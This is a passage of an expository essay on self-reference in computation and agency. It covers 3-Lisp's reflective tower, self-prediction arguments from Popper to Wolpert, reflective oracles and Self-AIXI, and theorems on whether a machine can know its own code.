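Smith's example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore, where she can work out what went wrong without having to steer. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe tipped over, which a general description of herself wouldn't tell her. Her conclusions also have to affect how she paddles next time.

Debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults in running programs, already had some of these features. A debugger displays the records the machine uses to run the program. These records determine what the program does next, so they are always true of it, and a programmer who edits them changes what the program does. The engineer's file, by contrast, could be made false by a fault elsewhere in the agent. The vantage point is harder to arrange, because the debugger's own records may be among those it examines,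 and it must avoid disturbing them.

### The reflective tower

While an interpreter runs a program, it keeps track of the expression it is working on, the values of the variables, and what remains to be done with the result. Lisp programmers call the variables' values the environment and the remaining work the continuation. In Lisp, 2 + 3*x* is written `(+ 2 (* 3 x))`. Suppose *x* is 4. While the interpreter works out `(* 3 x)`, the environment records that value of *x*, and the continuation is to add the product to 2 and print the sum.

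Programmers had long written interpreters for Lisp in Lisp. Such a program is an account of how Lisp works, but editing its data has no effect on the interpreter that is running it. Smith solved this in 3-Lisp by using the account itself, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp, to run the user's program. Another copy of the interpreter runs that one, and so on without end. The user's program is at level 0 of this "reflective tower", and the interpreters are at levels 1, 2, 3 and upwards.

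A program accesses its own state by calling a reflective procedure, which runs as part of the interpreter, one level above the program. The procedure receives the call's unprocessed arguments, the environment and the continuation. One line in the interpreter makes this possible.

Smith's simplest example is a procedure called `three`, which only passes the number 3 to the continuation it receives. The user's program might contain `(+ 11 (three))`.

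1. The interpreter at level 1 starts on the addition, deals with 11 and comes to `(three)`. The continuation is now to add the result to 11 and print the sum.
2. The interpreter finds that `three` is reflective, so it calls the procedure directly at level 1. It supplies an empty list of arguments, along with the environment and continuation of level 0.
3. While `three` runs at level 1, the interpreter at level 2 is running it, and the addition at level 0 waits.
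4. The procedure passes 3 to the continuation. Work resumes at level 0, and the program prints 14.

A reflective procedure can also leave the continuation unused. Des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, gives the example of `quit`, which returns the word "done". `quit` runs as part of the level 1 interpreter, so returning a result ends that interpreter and leaves the user at a level 2 prompt. If the user then types `(+ 2 (quit))`, the addition never happens and the next prompt comes from level 3. More useful procedures change the value of a variable, or save the continuation so that the program can return to the same point later.

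The tower keeps a self-model correct while the agent reads it. Level 0 is paused while a reflective procedure examines it, so a counter at level 0 keeps its value until the procedure finishes. The interpreter's code poses no problem either, because it is the same at every level.

A reflective procedure postpones the requirement that a self-model cover the process that reads it. The reading happens at level 1 and has its own environment and continuation, which the procedure does not receive. The procedure can get them by calling another reflective procedure at level 2, but only level 3 can examine the state of that second reading. A program can therefore inspect any particular act of access from the level above, but never all of them at once.

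### Running the tower on a finite machine

If every interpreter ran, the tower would be useless. If each level took ten steps to run one step of the level below, three interpreters would make a program 1,000 times slower, and with infinitely many the program would never complete its first step. Des Rivières noticed that almost all the levels are what he called "boring", because they only run the standard text of the interpreter. If a program calls no reflective procedures of its own, level 2 and everything above it are boring. If the program's own code also runs at level 1, the boring levels start at level 3.

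An ordinary implementation of Lisp can run a program whose code stays at level 0. If the program also puts code at level 1, the implementation can run a copy of the interpreter, which then runs the program. Each further level needs one more copy. Since the number of levels a program will need is usually unknown in advance, des Rivières first considered starting with no copies and restarting the computation with one more whenever the program needed another level. This works for any program that needs a finite number of levels, but it wastes a lot of time.

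The implementation creates a level when a program needs it, in the state that level would have reached if it had been running from the start. In the fuller version of the paper, des Rivières and Smith explain why it can do this without reconstructing the level's history. The interpreter's main procedures always end by calling one another, leaving no unfinished work to return to. So when one interpreter runs another, it has the same continuation each time it reaches one of these procedures, which is to print the final result and wait for more input. If no user code has run at the new level before, the implementation can supply this standard continuation, whatever the program below has been doing.

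The implementation also removes levels that have become boring, because each extra level typically slows a program by orders of magnitude. Removing levels is riskier than adding them because, as des Rivières (1983) warned in an earlier draft, a user's code might have left a "time bomb" at a higher level, a change that takes effect only later. The implementation therefore saves the continuation of each level it leaves and restores it if the program returns to that level.

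A program that climbs forever will never finish, just like an ordinary program that calls itself forever. The method has lasted well. A programmer retyped the 2,003 lines of the original implementation from Smith's thesis and, according to the web page *3-lisp*, got them running on a modern Lisp with only small changes.

### A description without running interpreters

Smith explained the tower using a language that already had reflection, which does little to help someone understand what reflection is. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, described the tower with ordinary mathematical functions instead. Their earlier model had no tower. In it, a procedure could receive the expression, environment and continuation as data, and then put changed versions back into the interpreter. But the model didn't specify what should happen next if a procedure finished without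 putting anything back, as `quit` does.

Their new description uses one running interpreter with an extra piece of data, the metacontinuation, which represents everything waiting at the levels above. It works roughly like a list of continuations, starting with the one for the next level up. To go up a level, the interpreter removes the first continuation from the list and resumes it. To go down, it adds its current continuation to the front of the list and starts a new one. When `quit` returns "done", the first continuation on the list receives the word and prints it.

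The tower is an endless list with a short definition. Apart from the numbers on the prompts, it is a fresh prompt followed by the tower itself, so it is a fixed point of adding a fresh prompt to the front. A computer has to work out only as much of the list as a program climbs. *Reification without Evaluation* presents another simple interpreter of this type and claims that anyone can build an infinite tower with common sense and "one simple trick".

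Taken literally, Smith's version has the same problem as Anne's borrowed sugar. The interpreter at level 1 contains no instructions for adding two numbers. To add 2 and 3, it uses the addition provided by level 2, which uses the addition provided by level 3, and so on, so no level does any arithmetic. Smith compared the answer to a lightning bolt sent down from the top of the tower. In practice the implementation does the addition, and a program can climb any number of levels without reaching it.

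Smith accepted that designers of reflective languages have to choose what to make visible. In 3-Lisp, programs can examine their variables and flow of control, but the interpreter's text doesn't include how the system handles errors, stores data, or reads and prints. A designer could write a more detailed interpreter that covered these too. Smith had no such solution for the activity that makes a program run. He wrote that 3-Lisp has no way to refer to it because he had no theory of what a process is.

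## Predicting one's own next act

A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp examines a paused program, so its findings cannot affect the program until the examination is over. An agent that predicts its own next act, however, may act differently because of the prediction.

Philosophers came to the problem through physics. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and could calculate the whole future from them. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even under classical physics, no such predictor could exist inside the world it predicts. He was arguing against "scientific determinism", the doctrine that science could in principle predict every event from within the world, to any desired precision. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes Popper's predictor as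 knowing every law of physics and able to do any calculation, but also as a physical machine that belongs to the system it has to predict.

### Popper's arguments

Popper saw both a physical and a logical obstacle. The physical one comes from interaction between a system and its predictor. Once the system finds out what the predictor is doing, its later behaviour depends on the predictor's. The two then form a single system, so the predictor must also predict itself.

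He based the logical obstacle on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, but the connection is weaker than it seems, because Gödel's unprovable sentence is about all numbers and a prediction is only about what a machine does by a certain time. Arithmetic can prove every true statement about a program's first million steps, because a proof can go through the steps one by one. The difficulty is that the proof may take longer than running the steps, like the self-simulation that kept falling further behind.

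Popper also compared a self-predictor to the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life. If he lived forever and kept to that rate, he would eventually write about every day, reaching the thousandth in the thousandth year, but the record would never be up to date. A predictor has the same problem if it needs a complete account of its present state before it can start predicting, because compiling the account adds to what the account must cover.

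Writing faster doesn't help. Suppose an agent has ten unrecorded events, and writing an entry is an event that also needs an entry. Each entry removes one event from the backlog and adds another, so the backlog stays at ten. But a rule stored in advance could cover the whole series: "every event after the tenth is an entry about the event ten places before it". Royce's single plan covered all his maps in the same way. So the Shandy argument applies to an agent that has to learn about itself one event at a time. An agent that starts with its code, its initial state and its inputs can calculate its later states instead, if it has the time.

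### MacKay's argument and the reply to it

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied the problem to people in a 1967 lecture. He supposed that the brain works as mechanically as clockwork, and that a computer can predict its behaviour from a full account of its workings without disturbing it. If the person then learns the prediction, the new information changes their brain, but the computer's calculation was for a brain that had not received it.

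Takács adapts this to an agent called Peter, who reads the computer's output himself. The laws *L* and the state *S* of his brain imply that he will make decision *P*. Reading this prediction puts his brain into a new state, *S′*, so the computer must work out what follows from *L* and *S′*. If it shows Peter the new result, *P′*, his state changes again, and so on, as in the access regress but with forecasts instead of descriptions.

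Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision. The argument is weak where it assumes that a change in Peter's brain must make the forecast wrong. Suppose Peter would work for 4 hours today if he saw no forecast, and each hour in a forecast makes him work half an hour longer. A forecast of 4 hours makes him work 6, a forecast of 6 makes him work 7, and a forecast of 7 makes him work 7.5. The series approaches 8, and a forecast of 8 makes him work 4 + 8/2 = 8 hours. The computer can calculate this fixed point before it shows him anything.

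Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes the same reply to an earlier claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of its subject learning it. He says that adaptive control theory, which engineers use to design controllers that adjust themselves as they run, refutes this claim. A forecast that allows for this effect may be correct only if the subject sees it. If the computer does not show Peter its forecast of 8 hours, for example, he works 4.

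When Peter chooses between tea and coffee, his decision can relate to a forecast in only four ways. He might have tea whatever the forecast, have coffee whatever the forecast, follow the forecast, or defy it. In each of the first two cases, one forecast is correct. If he follows the forecast, either one would be correct, and only if he defies it can no forecast be correct. Reading the forecast changes Peter's brain in all four cases, so that change can't be what makes prediction impossible. The same reply works against Popper's physical obstacle, since a predictor and its subject can depend on each other and still have a fixed point.

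Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the argument assumed a subject who wants to defeat the prediction. Takács illustrates it with a machine, adapted from an example by Richard Holton. At 11:59, a superintelligent computer must press a red or a blue button to predict which colour of bulb will be lit at noon. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other colour. The computer is always wrong, although anyone who sees which button it pressed can predict the bulb. The example counts against predictability from within, but it doesn't support Popper's further conclusion that the universe is indeterministic, because the circuit is completely deterministic.

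Philosophers disagree about what causes the failure. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that it requires a predictor inside the world, a subject that learns the prediction, and a subject that acts against it, so a predictor that withheld its prediction could be right. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that withholding the prediction isn't always enough, because a subject that can run the predictor's algorithm can work out the prediction and defy it. Even an observer outside the universe would therefore fail if it used that algorithm.

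Both sides seem to be right about different cases. An observer with another algorithm may well predict the subject correctly, but no single algorithm can correctly predict every subject that can run it. The undecidability of the halting problem rules out only a method that works for every program, so Takács is wrong to take Gijsbers's argument as proof that even an omniscient predictor could never predict a deterministic system.

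### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) looked for a limit that applies to observation, memory and prediction, whatever the laws of physics. He reduced an agent to two functions on *U*, the set of possible histories of the universe. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the question the agent considers in history *u* and any preparations it makes for answering. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. An inference device is any such pair (*X*, *Y*).

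Let Γ(*u*) be a quantity with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to γ?", meaning that in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the conclusion *Y*(*u*) is 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a robot predicts what its own hand will do and then carries out its prediction. It has four possible histories.

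| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Hand Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Will it go up? | 1 | up |
| *b* | Will it go up? | −1 | down |
| *c* | Will it stay down? | 1 | down |
| *d* | Will it stay down? | −1 | up |

Each setup guarantees a correct answer to one of the two questions, so the robot weakly infers the position of its own hand. The definition of weak inference allows agents to predict their own acts.

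It is also very permissive. If the robot always does the opposite of what it predicts, the last column is reversed and all four answers are wrong, yet the robot still weakly infers the position of its hand. The setup labelled "will it stay down?" now gives a 1 exactly when the hand goes up, so anyone who swaps the two labels has a reliable predictor. Wolpert acknowledges that a device counts as inferring the answer to a question even if it was considering a different one.

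Even by this standard, no device can infer its own conclusion function. To infer *Y*, the device would need a setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to the question "is *Y* equal to −1?", which asks whether the answer to this very question is no. The correct answer is 1 when *Y*(*u*) is −1, and −1 when *Y*(*u*) is 1, so it is always −*Y*(*u*). In every history with setup *x*, the device would therefore need

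*Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*).

At least one history has that setup, and in it *Y*(*u*) is either 1 or −1. Neither number equals its own negation, so no setup works.

This proves that for every device there is some function it does not infer, a result Wolpert calls the first Laplace's demon theorem. The proof makes no assumptions about time or computing power, so the theorem holds even if the device answers after the event or can compute things that no Turing machine can. It also holds if the universe is finite and free of chaos, and even if somebody feeds the future value into the agent's computer in advance, because the agent still has to reach its own conclusion. Unlike in Breuer's theorem, a larger record would make no difference.

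A question can be impossible for Laplace to answer correctly even if it doesn't mention his answer. Suppose someone asks him a yes-or-no question and he answers shortly before noon. Under deterministic laws, the histories in which he answers "yes" lead to a certain set of states at noon. The question is whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If he answers "yes", it will be inside, and if he answers "no", it will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

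Another device may be able to answer this question correctly. Laplace might therefore build a team of demons, each able to infer something the others cannot, and appoint an overseer to choose among them. But the team and its overseer produce one final answer, so together they are a single device, and the theorem applies to it.

The second demon theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Alice's device, with conclusion *Y*₁, and Bob's, with conclusion *Y*₂, could weakly infer each other's conclusions. Alice would have a setup that guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂, the correct answer to "is Bob's answer yes?". Bob would have a setup that guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, the correct answer to "is Alice's answer no?". Because the devices are distinguishable,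 some history contains both setups. In that history *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

It follows that in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others, regardless of speed or computing power. Two devices can infer each other only if setting up one of them restricts how the other can be set up.

### Reflective oracles

Wolpert's two theorems are about guaranteed yes-or-no answers. Predicting only the probability of each act doesn't help if the agent can respond to the exact number, like the agent that always pressed a button when the predicted probability was below ½. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removed the contradiction by restricting what a machine can find out about its own probabilities.

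In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, they cannot both predict perfectly, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each simulates the other, neither ever finishes.

In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers a machine's questions, including some that no program could answer. A reflective oracle *O* answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult *O* themselves. Each question names a machine *M* and a fraction *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. Provided that *M* is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

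- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose *M* queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem lets *M* refer to its own code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

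1. If 1 − *q* were greater than ½, the oracle would always answer 1. Then *q* would be 1, and 1 − *q* would be 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − *q* were less than ½, the oracle would always answer 0. Then *q* would be 0, and 1 − *q* would be 1, another contradiction.
3. The only remaining possibility is that 1 − *q* is exactly ½. The third rule then lets the oracle answer 1 half the time, which makes *q* equal to ½ as required.

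If *M* asked about 0.3 instead of ½, the same reasoning would give *q* = 0.7, and *M* would output 1 with probability 0.3.

*M* still can't use the oracle to predict what it will do on a particular run. Each answer is wrong as a forecast of the next output, because *M* always does the opposite. The answers are correct only as statements about a probability of ½.

A machine can estimate the probability that it will take a given action by asking an oracle whether that probability is above ½, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above ¼ or ¾. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. But the machine can't reliably detect an exact value, because the oracle may give the same answers for a probability of exactly ½ as for one slightly above it. The machine therefore can't reliably do one thing when the probability is exactly ½ and another when it isn't.

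An agent can use such an oracle to choose its acts without simulating itself. Suppose action 0 would have utility 1 and action 1 would have utility 0.75. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine *E* that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. The oracle answers 0, meaning no, so the agent takes action 0. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this method always picks an action with the highest expected utility. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability ½.

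### Why a reflective oracle exists

The calculation for *M* gave consistent odds for one question, but a reflective oracle needs consistent odds for every question at once, and the machines may query it about one another in endless loops.

To prove that such odds exist, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary guess at all the oracle's odds and all the machines' output probabilities. A correction rule gives the permitted replacements for that guess. If the guessed probability for a machine is above *p*, the replacement answer must be 1. If it is below *p*, the answer must be 0, and if it equals *p*, any odds are allowed. The rule also corrects each machine's output probability by following one step of its computation. If that step consults the oracle, the new probability is the average of the probabilities for the two possible continuations, weighted by the odds of the two answers.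 A guess that is among its own permitted replacements is a fixed point and gives a reflective oracle.

The machine *M* shows why the third rule is necessary. When the guess for *q* is below ½, *M* outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the replacement is 1. When the guess is above ½, the replacement is 0. Without the third rule, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and never meet the diagonal line on which the replacement equals the guess. The third rule permits every value from 0 to 1 when the guess is exactly ½, which fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at ½.

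Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture to rules that assign a set of points to each point of a compact, convex region. A set is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members. If every assigned set is non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph of the rule includes all its limit points, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. The oracle must be able to randomise because the set {0, 1} is not convex, while the interval from 0 to 1 is. Since there are infinitely many questions, the proof uses Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

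There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose a machine queries a reflective oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the oracle's answer. Probabilities of 0, ½ and 1 are all consistent, so the machine's behaviour depends on which reflective oracle it uses as well as on its code. The eighth digit of Turing's machine was similarly undetermined when it only had to equal itself.

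### What limit-computable means

Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but gives no way to calculate it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to machines with more than two possible outputs.

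A function is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right value, even if nobody can tell how close any approximation is. The halting problem is limit-computable. Sung's record of whether a program has halted shows 0 until the program halts and 1 afterwards, so the latest entry changes at most once and always ends up correct, although no run of zeros rules out a later 1.

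A program that calculated the oracle's odds to a known accuracy would bring back the contradiction. Suppose its estimates were always within ¼ of the true odds. A machine could then use it to estimate the odds for a question about itself, and output 0 if the estimate was at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Because the machine tosses no coins, the oracle's answer about it would have to be certain, and the machine would always output the opposite.

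### Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI, proposed by Catt and colleagues in 2023, predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It has a model of the environment, ξ, and a self-model, ζ. The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies, where a policy gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. After a history *h*, Self-AIXI chooses an action *a* that maximises

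*V*(*ha*), the expected future reward if the environment follows ξ and all later actions follow ζ.

The history includes Self-AIXI's own earlier choices, so Self-AIXI can use them to update ζ and predict its later choices. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the mixture ζ contains Self-AIXI's actual policy. This is an example of the grain-of-truth property, which requires an agent's beliefs to give some weight to the truth.

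That assumption leads to a regress. Suppose the mixture leaves out the agent's policy, and an engineer adds it. The addition changes the self-model's predictions about later actions, which may change the best action now. The agent then has a new policy, which the mixture may also leave out. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the same loop for two players who model each other. They point out that the solution must be a fixed point, meaning a collection that already contains the agents that use it.

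Wyeth and colleagues construct such a collection for Self-AIXI, made up of every policy that a coin-tossing machine can carry out using a given reflective oracle. They prove that the collection has a dominant member, ζ, which means that for every policy π in the collection there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. When Self-AIXI uses ζ as its self-model, its own policy is also in the collection. One version of the theorem covers environment models that an ordinary program can estimate to any chosen accuracy, and another covers environments that also use the oracle.

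So the agent can have a self-model that gives weight to its actual policy, even though the policy depends on the self-model. The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI is still incomplete, because Catt and colleagues also assumed that the agent is "reasonable off-policy". According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this technical condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

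### Agents that predict themselves as part of the universe

Self-AIXI updates its self-model only on its actions and its environment model only on what it observes. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models in agents that have beliefs about whole universes, where a universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its observations and rewards. The agent's mixture of universes, ρ, yields both a self-model and an environment model. The self-model, ρ(*a* | *h*), is the probability of action *a* after history *h*. The environment model, ρ(*e* | *ha*), is the probability of observing *e* after that action.

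An agent's own act can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. If it kept its beliefs about itself and the other player separate, it would expect its copy to cooperate half the time whatever it did. It would then expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. With joint beliefs, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy cooperates too, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

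This way of choosing is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to cooperate. Causal decision theorists would ignore the evidence and defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential method partly because it opens new routes to cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason concerns the method's results more than whether its reasoning is correct.

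Their convergence theorem holds whichever way the agent chooses. Let υ be the true universe, including the agent's actual policy. If ρ dominates υ in the same sense as before, then with probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and υ give to any set of possible futures shrinks to zero as the history grows. So the agent's predictions of its own acts become as good as predictions made with full knowledge of υ.

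The theorem assumes that ρ dominates υ, which is hard to ensure because υ contains an agent that uses ρ. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition either with reflective oracles or with a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which they prove exists. This predictor can consistently reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

Even then, an agent with two options is never certain which one it will take. To plan the best response to its environment model, it needs a ρ that gives every available action a positive probability after every history. Otherwise ρ would give no prediction for what follows an action with zero probability. So even if the agent's policy is deterministic, the probability it gives to its actual choice approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the policy randomises, the agent can at best learn the probability of each action.

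The agent also can't tell how accurate its predictions have become. In results of this kind, the total prediction error has an upper bound proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the weight the agent gave the true universe at the start. The bound grows slowly as *w* shrinks, and is only twice as large for a weight of one in a million as for one in a thousand. But to calculate it, the agent would have to know which universe is true.

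The theorem covers only predictions that start from the history that actually occurs, so it doesn't ensure that the agent is right about what it would have done after a different history. Accurate predictions also don't reveal the agent's code, since different programs can behave identically.

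## Whether a machine can know its own code

An agent may be unable to work out its code from its behaviour, but Kleene's recursion theorem gives every program another way to obtain its own text. A program can have this text without knowing that it is its own. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt proved that if an idealised machine knows that everything it knows is true, it can't also know which program it is. Later work showed that a machine can have either piece of knowledge without the other.

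### An idealised knowing machine

Suppose an engineer asks a machine to list everything it knows that it can express in the language of arithmetic plus a symbol, K, for its own knowledge. The list might begin with "1 + 1 = 2" and go on to K(1 + 1 = 2), which means "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". Samuel Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) treats such a machine simply as the set of sentences on its list. The machine has unlimited time and memory, and need not be conscious.

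Let "list *e*" be the set of sentences that program number *e* produces. A machine has code *e* if list *e* contains exactly the sentences it knows. It also has to meet four requirements:

- It knows the laws of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
- If it knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ", it knows ψ.
- It knows that it meets the first two requirements.
- It is factive, which means that everything it knows is true.

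A machine that lists nothing is factive but fails the first requirement, and one that lists every sentence isn't factive, because its list includes the false sentence 0 = 1.

A simpler machine, which lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic, has a code *e* but doesn't know it. Arithmetic can prove that a program produces a given output, so the machine's list includes "the sentence '1 + 1 = 2' is on list *e*". But it doesn't include K(1 + 1 = 2), because the axioms of arithmetic don't connect K with list *e* or with anything else. The machine has correct information about program *e* without knowing that it is program *e*. To know its code, it would have to know, for every sentence φ, that K(φ) is true if and only if φ is on list *e*. To know that it is factive, it would have to know "if K(φ), then φ" for every φ.

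### Reinhardt's theorem

Reinhardt's theorem is that no machine meeting the four requirements can know both its own code and that it is factive. Alexander's short proof uses the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence *R* that is provably equivalent in arithmetic to "*R* is not on list *e*". Suppose a machine with code *e* knows that *e* is its code and that it is factive.

1. If *R* were false, it would be on list *e*. The machine would then know *R*, and by factivity *R* would be true. So *R* is true.
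2. Step 1 needs only some arithmetic, the statement that K(*R*) is true if and only if *R* is on list *e*, and the statement "if K(*R*), then *R*". The machine knows all of these, so it can reach the same conclusion, and it knows *R*.
3. *R* is therefore on list *e*, which makes it false. This contradicts step 1.

Step 1 of the proof requires only that the machine be factive. Step 2 is the only step that requires the machine to know it is factive, because it assumes that the machine knows "if K(*R*), then *R*". If the machine is factive without knowing it, step 2 fails and there is no contradiction. *R* is then a true sentence that the machine never lists, much like Gödel's sentence *G*.

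According to Alexander, Reinhardt's version included this assumption in a general requirement that the machine know the principles that describe it, rather than stating it separately. This made it easy to conclude that a machine can't know its own code at all.

### Knowing that one has some code

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know both that everything it knows is true and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. For every formula with a blank for a number, Carlson's machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers that the machine knows make the formula true.

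The machine can't repeat Reinhardt's argument, because it has no particular number *e* to put into *R*, but it can make a similar one. This argument uses the formula "program *x* does not list the number *x*". The machine knows that some program *e* lists exactly the numbers for which the machine knows this formula to be true. If program *e* listed *e*, the machine would know that program *e* does not list *e*, which would be false. So program *e* doesn't list *e*, and the machine doesn't know this. Carlson's machine can follow this reasoning, since it knows that it is factive. It therefore knows that some true sentence of this form is missing from its list, but not which one.

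The hard part is proving that such a machine is factive. Its list contains the consequences of a set of axioms, and some of those axioms state that whatever is on the list is true, so checking the axioms directly would be circular. Alexander (2013) explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* that Carlson dated each use of K with an ordinal, so that the machine's knowledge at one time could be about its knowledge at earlier times. Carlson showed that the dates eventually stop mattering. At certain infinite ordinals, the machine knows a sentence about its earlier knowledge if and only if it knows that sentence at the next such ordinal.

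Alexander found a more elementary proof for a machine that knows less about its own reasoning. For example, it knows only in restricted cases that its knowledge is closed under logic. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) traces the difficulty of Carlson's proof to his machines' knowledge of their own truthfulness. A machine that knows its exact code cannot know that it is truthful, and it is much easier to build.

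### A machine that knows its exact code

If an engineer adds the axiom "my code is *n*" to a machine with code *n*, the axiom's new consequences change the machine's list, and the axiom may no longer be true. Correcting the number may change the list again, so the access regress recurs with code numbers instead of files.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2014) avoids the series by finding a fixed point. Some technical details aside, the construction has four steps.

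1. For each number *n*, write a set of axioms, *A*(*n*). It contains the axioms of arithmetic, the principles of logical reasoning about K, and, for every φ, the statement that K(φ) is true if and only if φ is on list *n*. It also states that the machine knows each of these axioms, but not that the machine is factive.
2. Write a program that lists every consequence of *A*(*n*). A computer can do this for any *n*, so let *f*(*n*) be the code number of the resulting program.
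3. By the recursion theorem, there is a number *e* for which list *e* and list *f*(*e*) are the same. List *e* therefore contains exactly the consequences of *A*(*e*).
4. Let the machine know exactly the sentences on list *e*.

The axioms about the machine's code are now true. Alexander checks that the other axioms are true, and the consequences of true axioms are true, so the machine is factive. Factivity is the conclusion of this argument, not an axiom the machine knows. If the engineer had made it one, the machine could have proved *R*, and its list would have been inconsistent.

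Because the machine knows its code, there is also no sentence that it knows it doesn't know. If there were, it could prove that the sentence was missing from its own list, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Carlson's machine, by contrast, knows that it doesn't know 0 = 1, because it knows that everything it knows is true. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because Carlson's machine can't turn the statement about its knowledge into one about the output of a particular program.

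The machine also "knows" its code only in a weak sense. It receives its code number as an axiom and counts as knowing it only because the axiom is true. If an engineer had entered the wrong number, the machine would still have listed the false axioms. Like the agent whose file no longer matched its code, it might have had no way to detect the error.

### The Knower paradox

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a related contradiction, the Knower paradox, which doesn't involve codes. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, explains it with a Mr X and a sentence *S*, "Mr X does not know *S*". If Mr X knew *S*, it would be true, so he wouldn't know it. Therefore he doesn't know *S*, which means *S* is true. But if Mr X follows this argument, he comes to know *S*, which is a contradiction. Someone else can know *S* without contradiction.

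This is Reinhardt's argument with "Mr X does not know *S*" in place of "*R* is not on list *e*". Mr X does not need to know his own code, because Bolander treats knowledge as a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences. In Alexander's language, K is instead an operator that attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. The diagonal lemma needs a property of code numbers, and with such an operator a machine can express its knowledge as a property of this kind only if it knows its own code.

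Bolander chose the predicate to let agents make general statements about their own knowledge, such as "some of my beliefs are false". This choice makes several plausible sets of principles inconsistent. Montague proved in 1963 that an agent can't know arithmetic, reason logically, be factive and know that it is factive all at once. Richmond Thomason derived a similar contradiction about belief in 1980.

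Bolander added a result that doesn't depend on whether the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose an agent believes the theorems of arithmetic, its beliefs are closed under logic, and it never believes both a sentence and its negation. Suppose it also has perfect introspection, so that if it believes something, it believes that it does, and if it doesn't, it believes that it doesn't. Let *N* be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "I do not believe *N*".

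1. If the agent believed *N*, it would believe that it didn't believe *N*. By introspection, it would also believe that it did. It never has contradictory beliefs, so it doesn't believe *N*.
2. By introspection, it then believes that it doesn't believe *N*. This is equivalent to *N*, so it believes *N*, which contradicts step 1.

*N* is an artificial sentence, but ordinary ones can cause the same trouble. Bolander imagines a robot that moves blocks around and has no information about a new, striped block. It should realise this and ask where the block is. But if it knows "I know nothing about the striped block", it knows something about the striped block, so the sentence is false.

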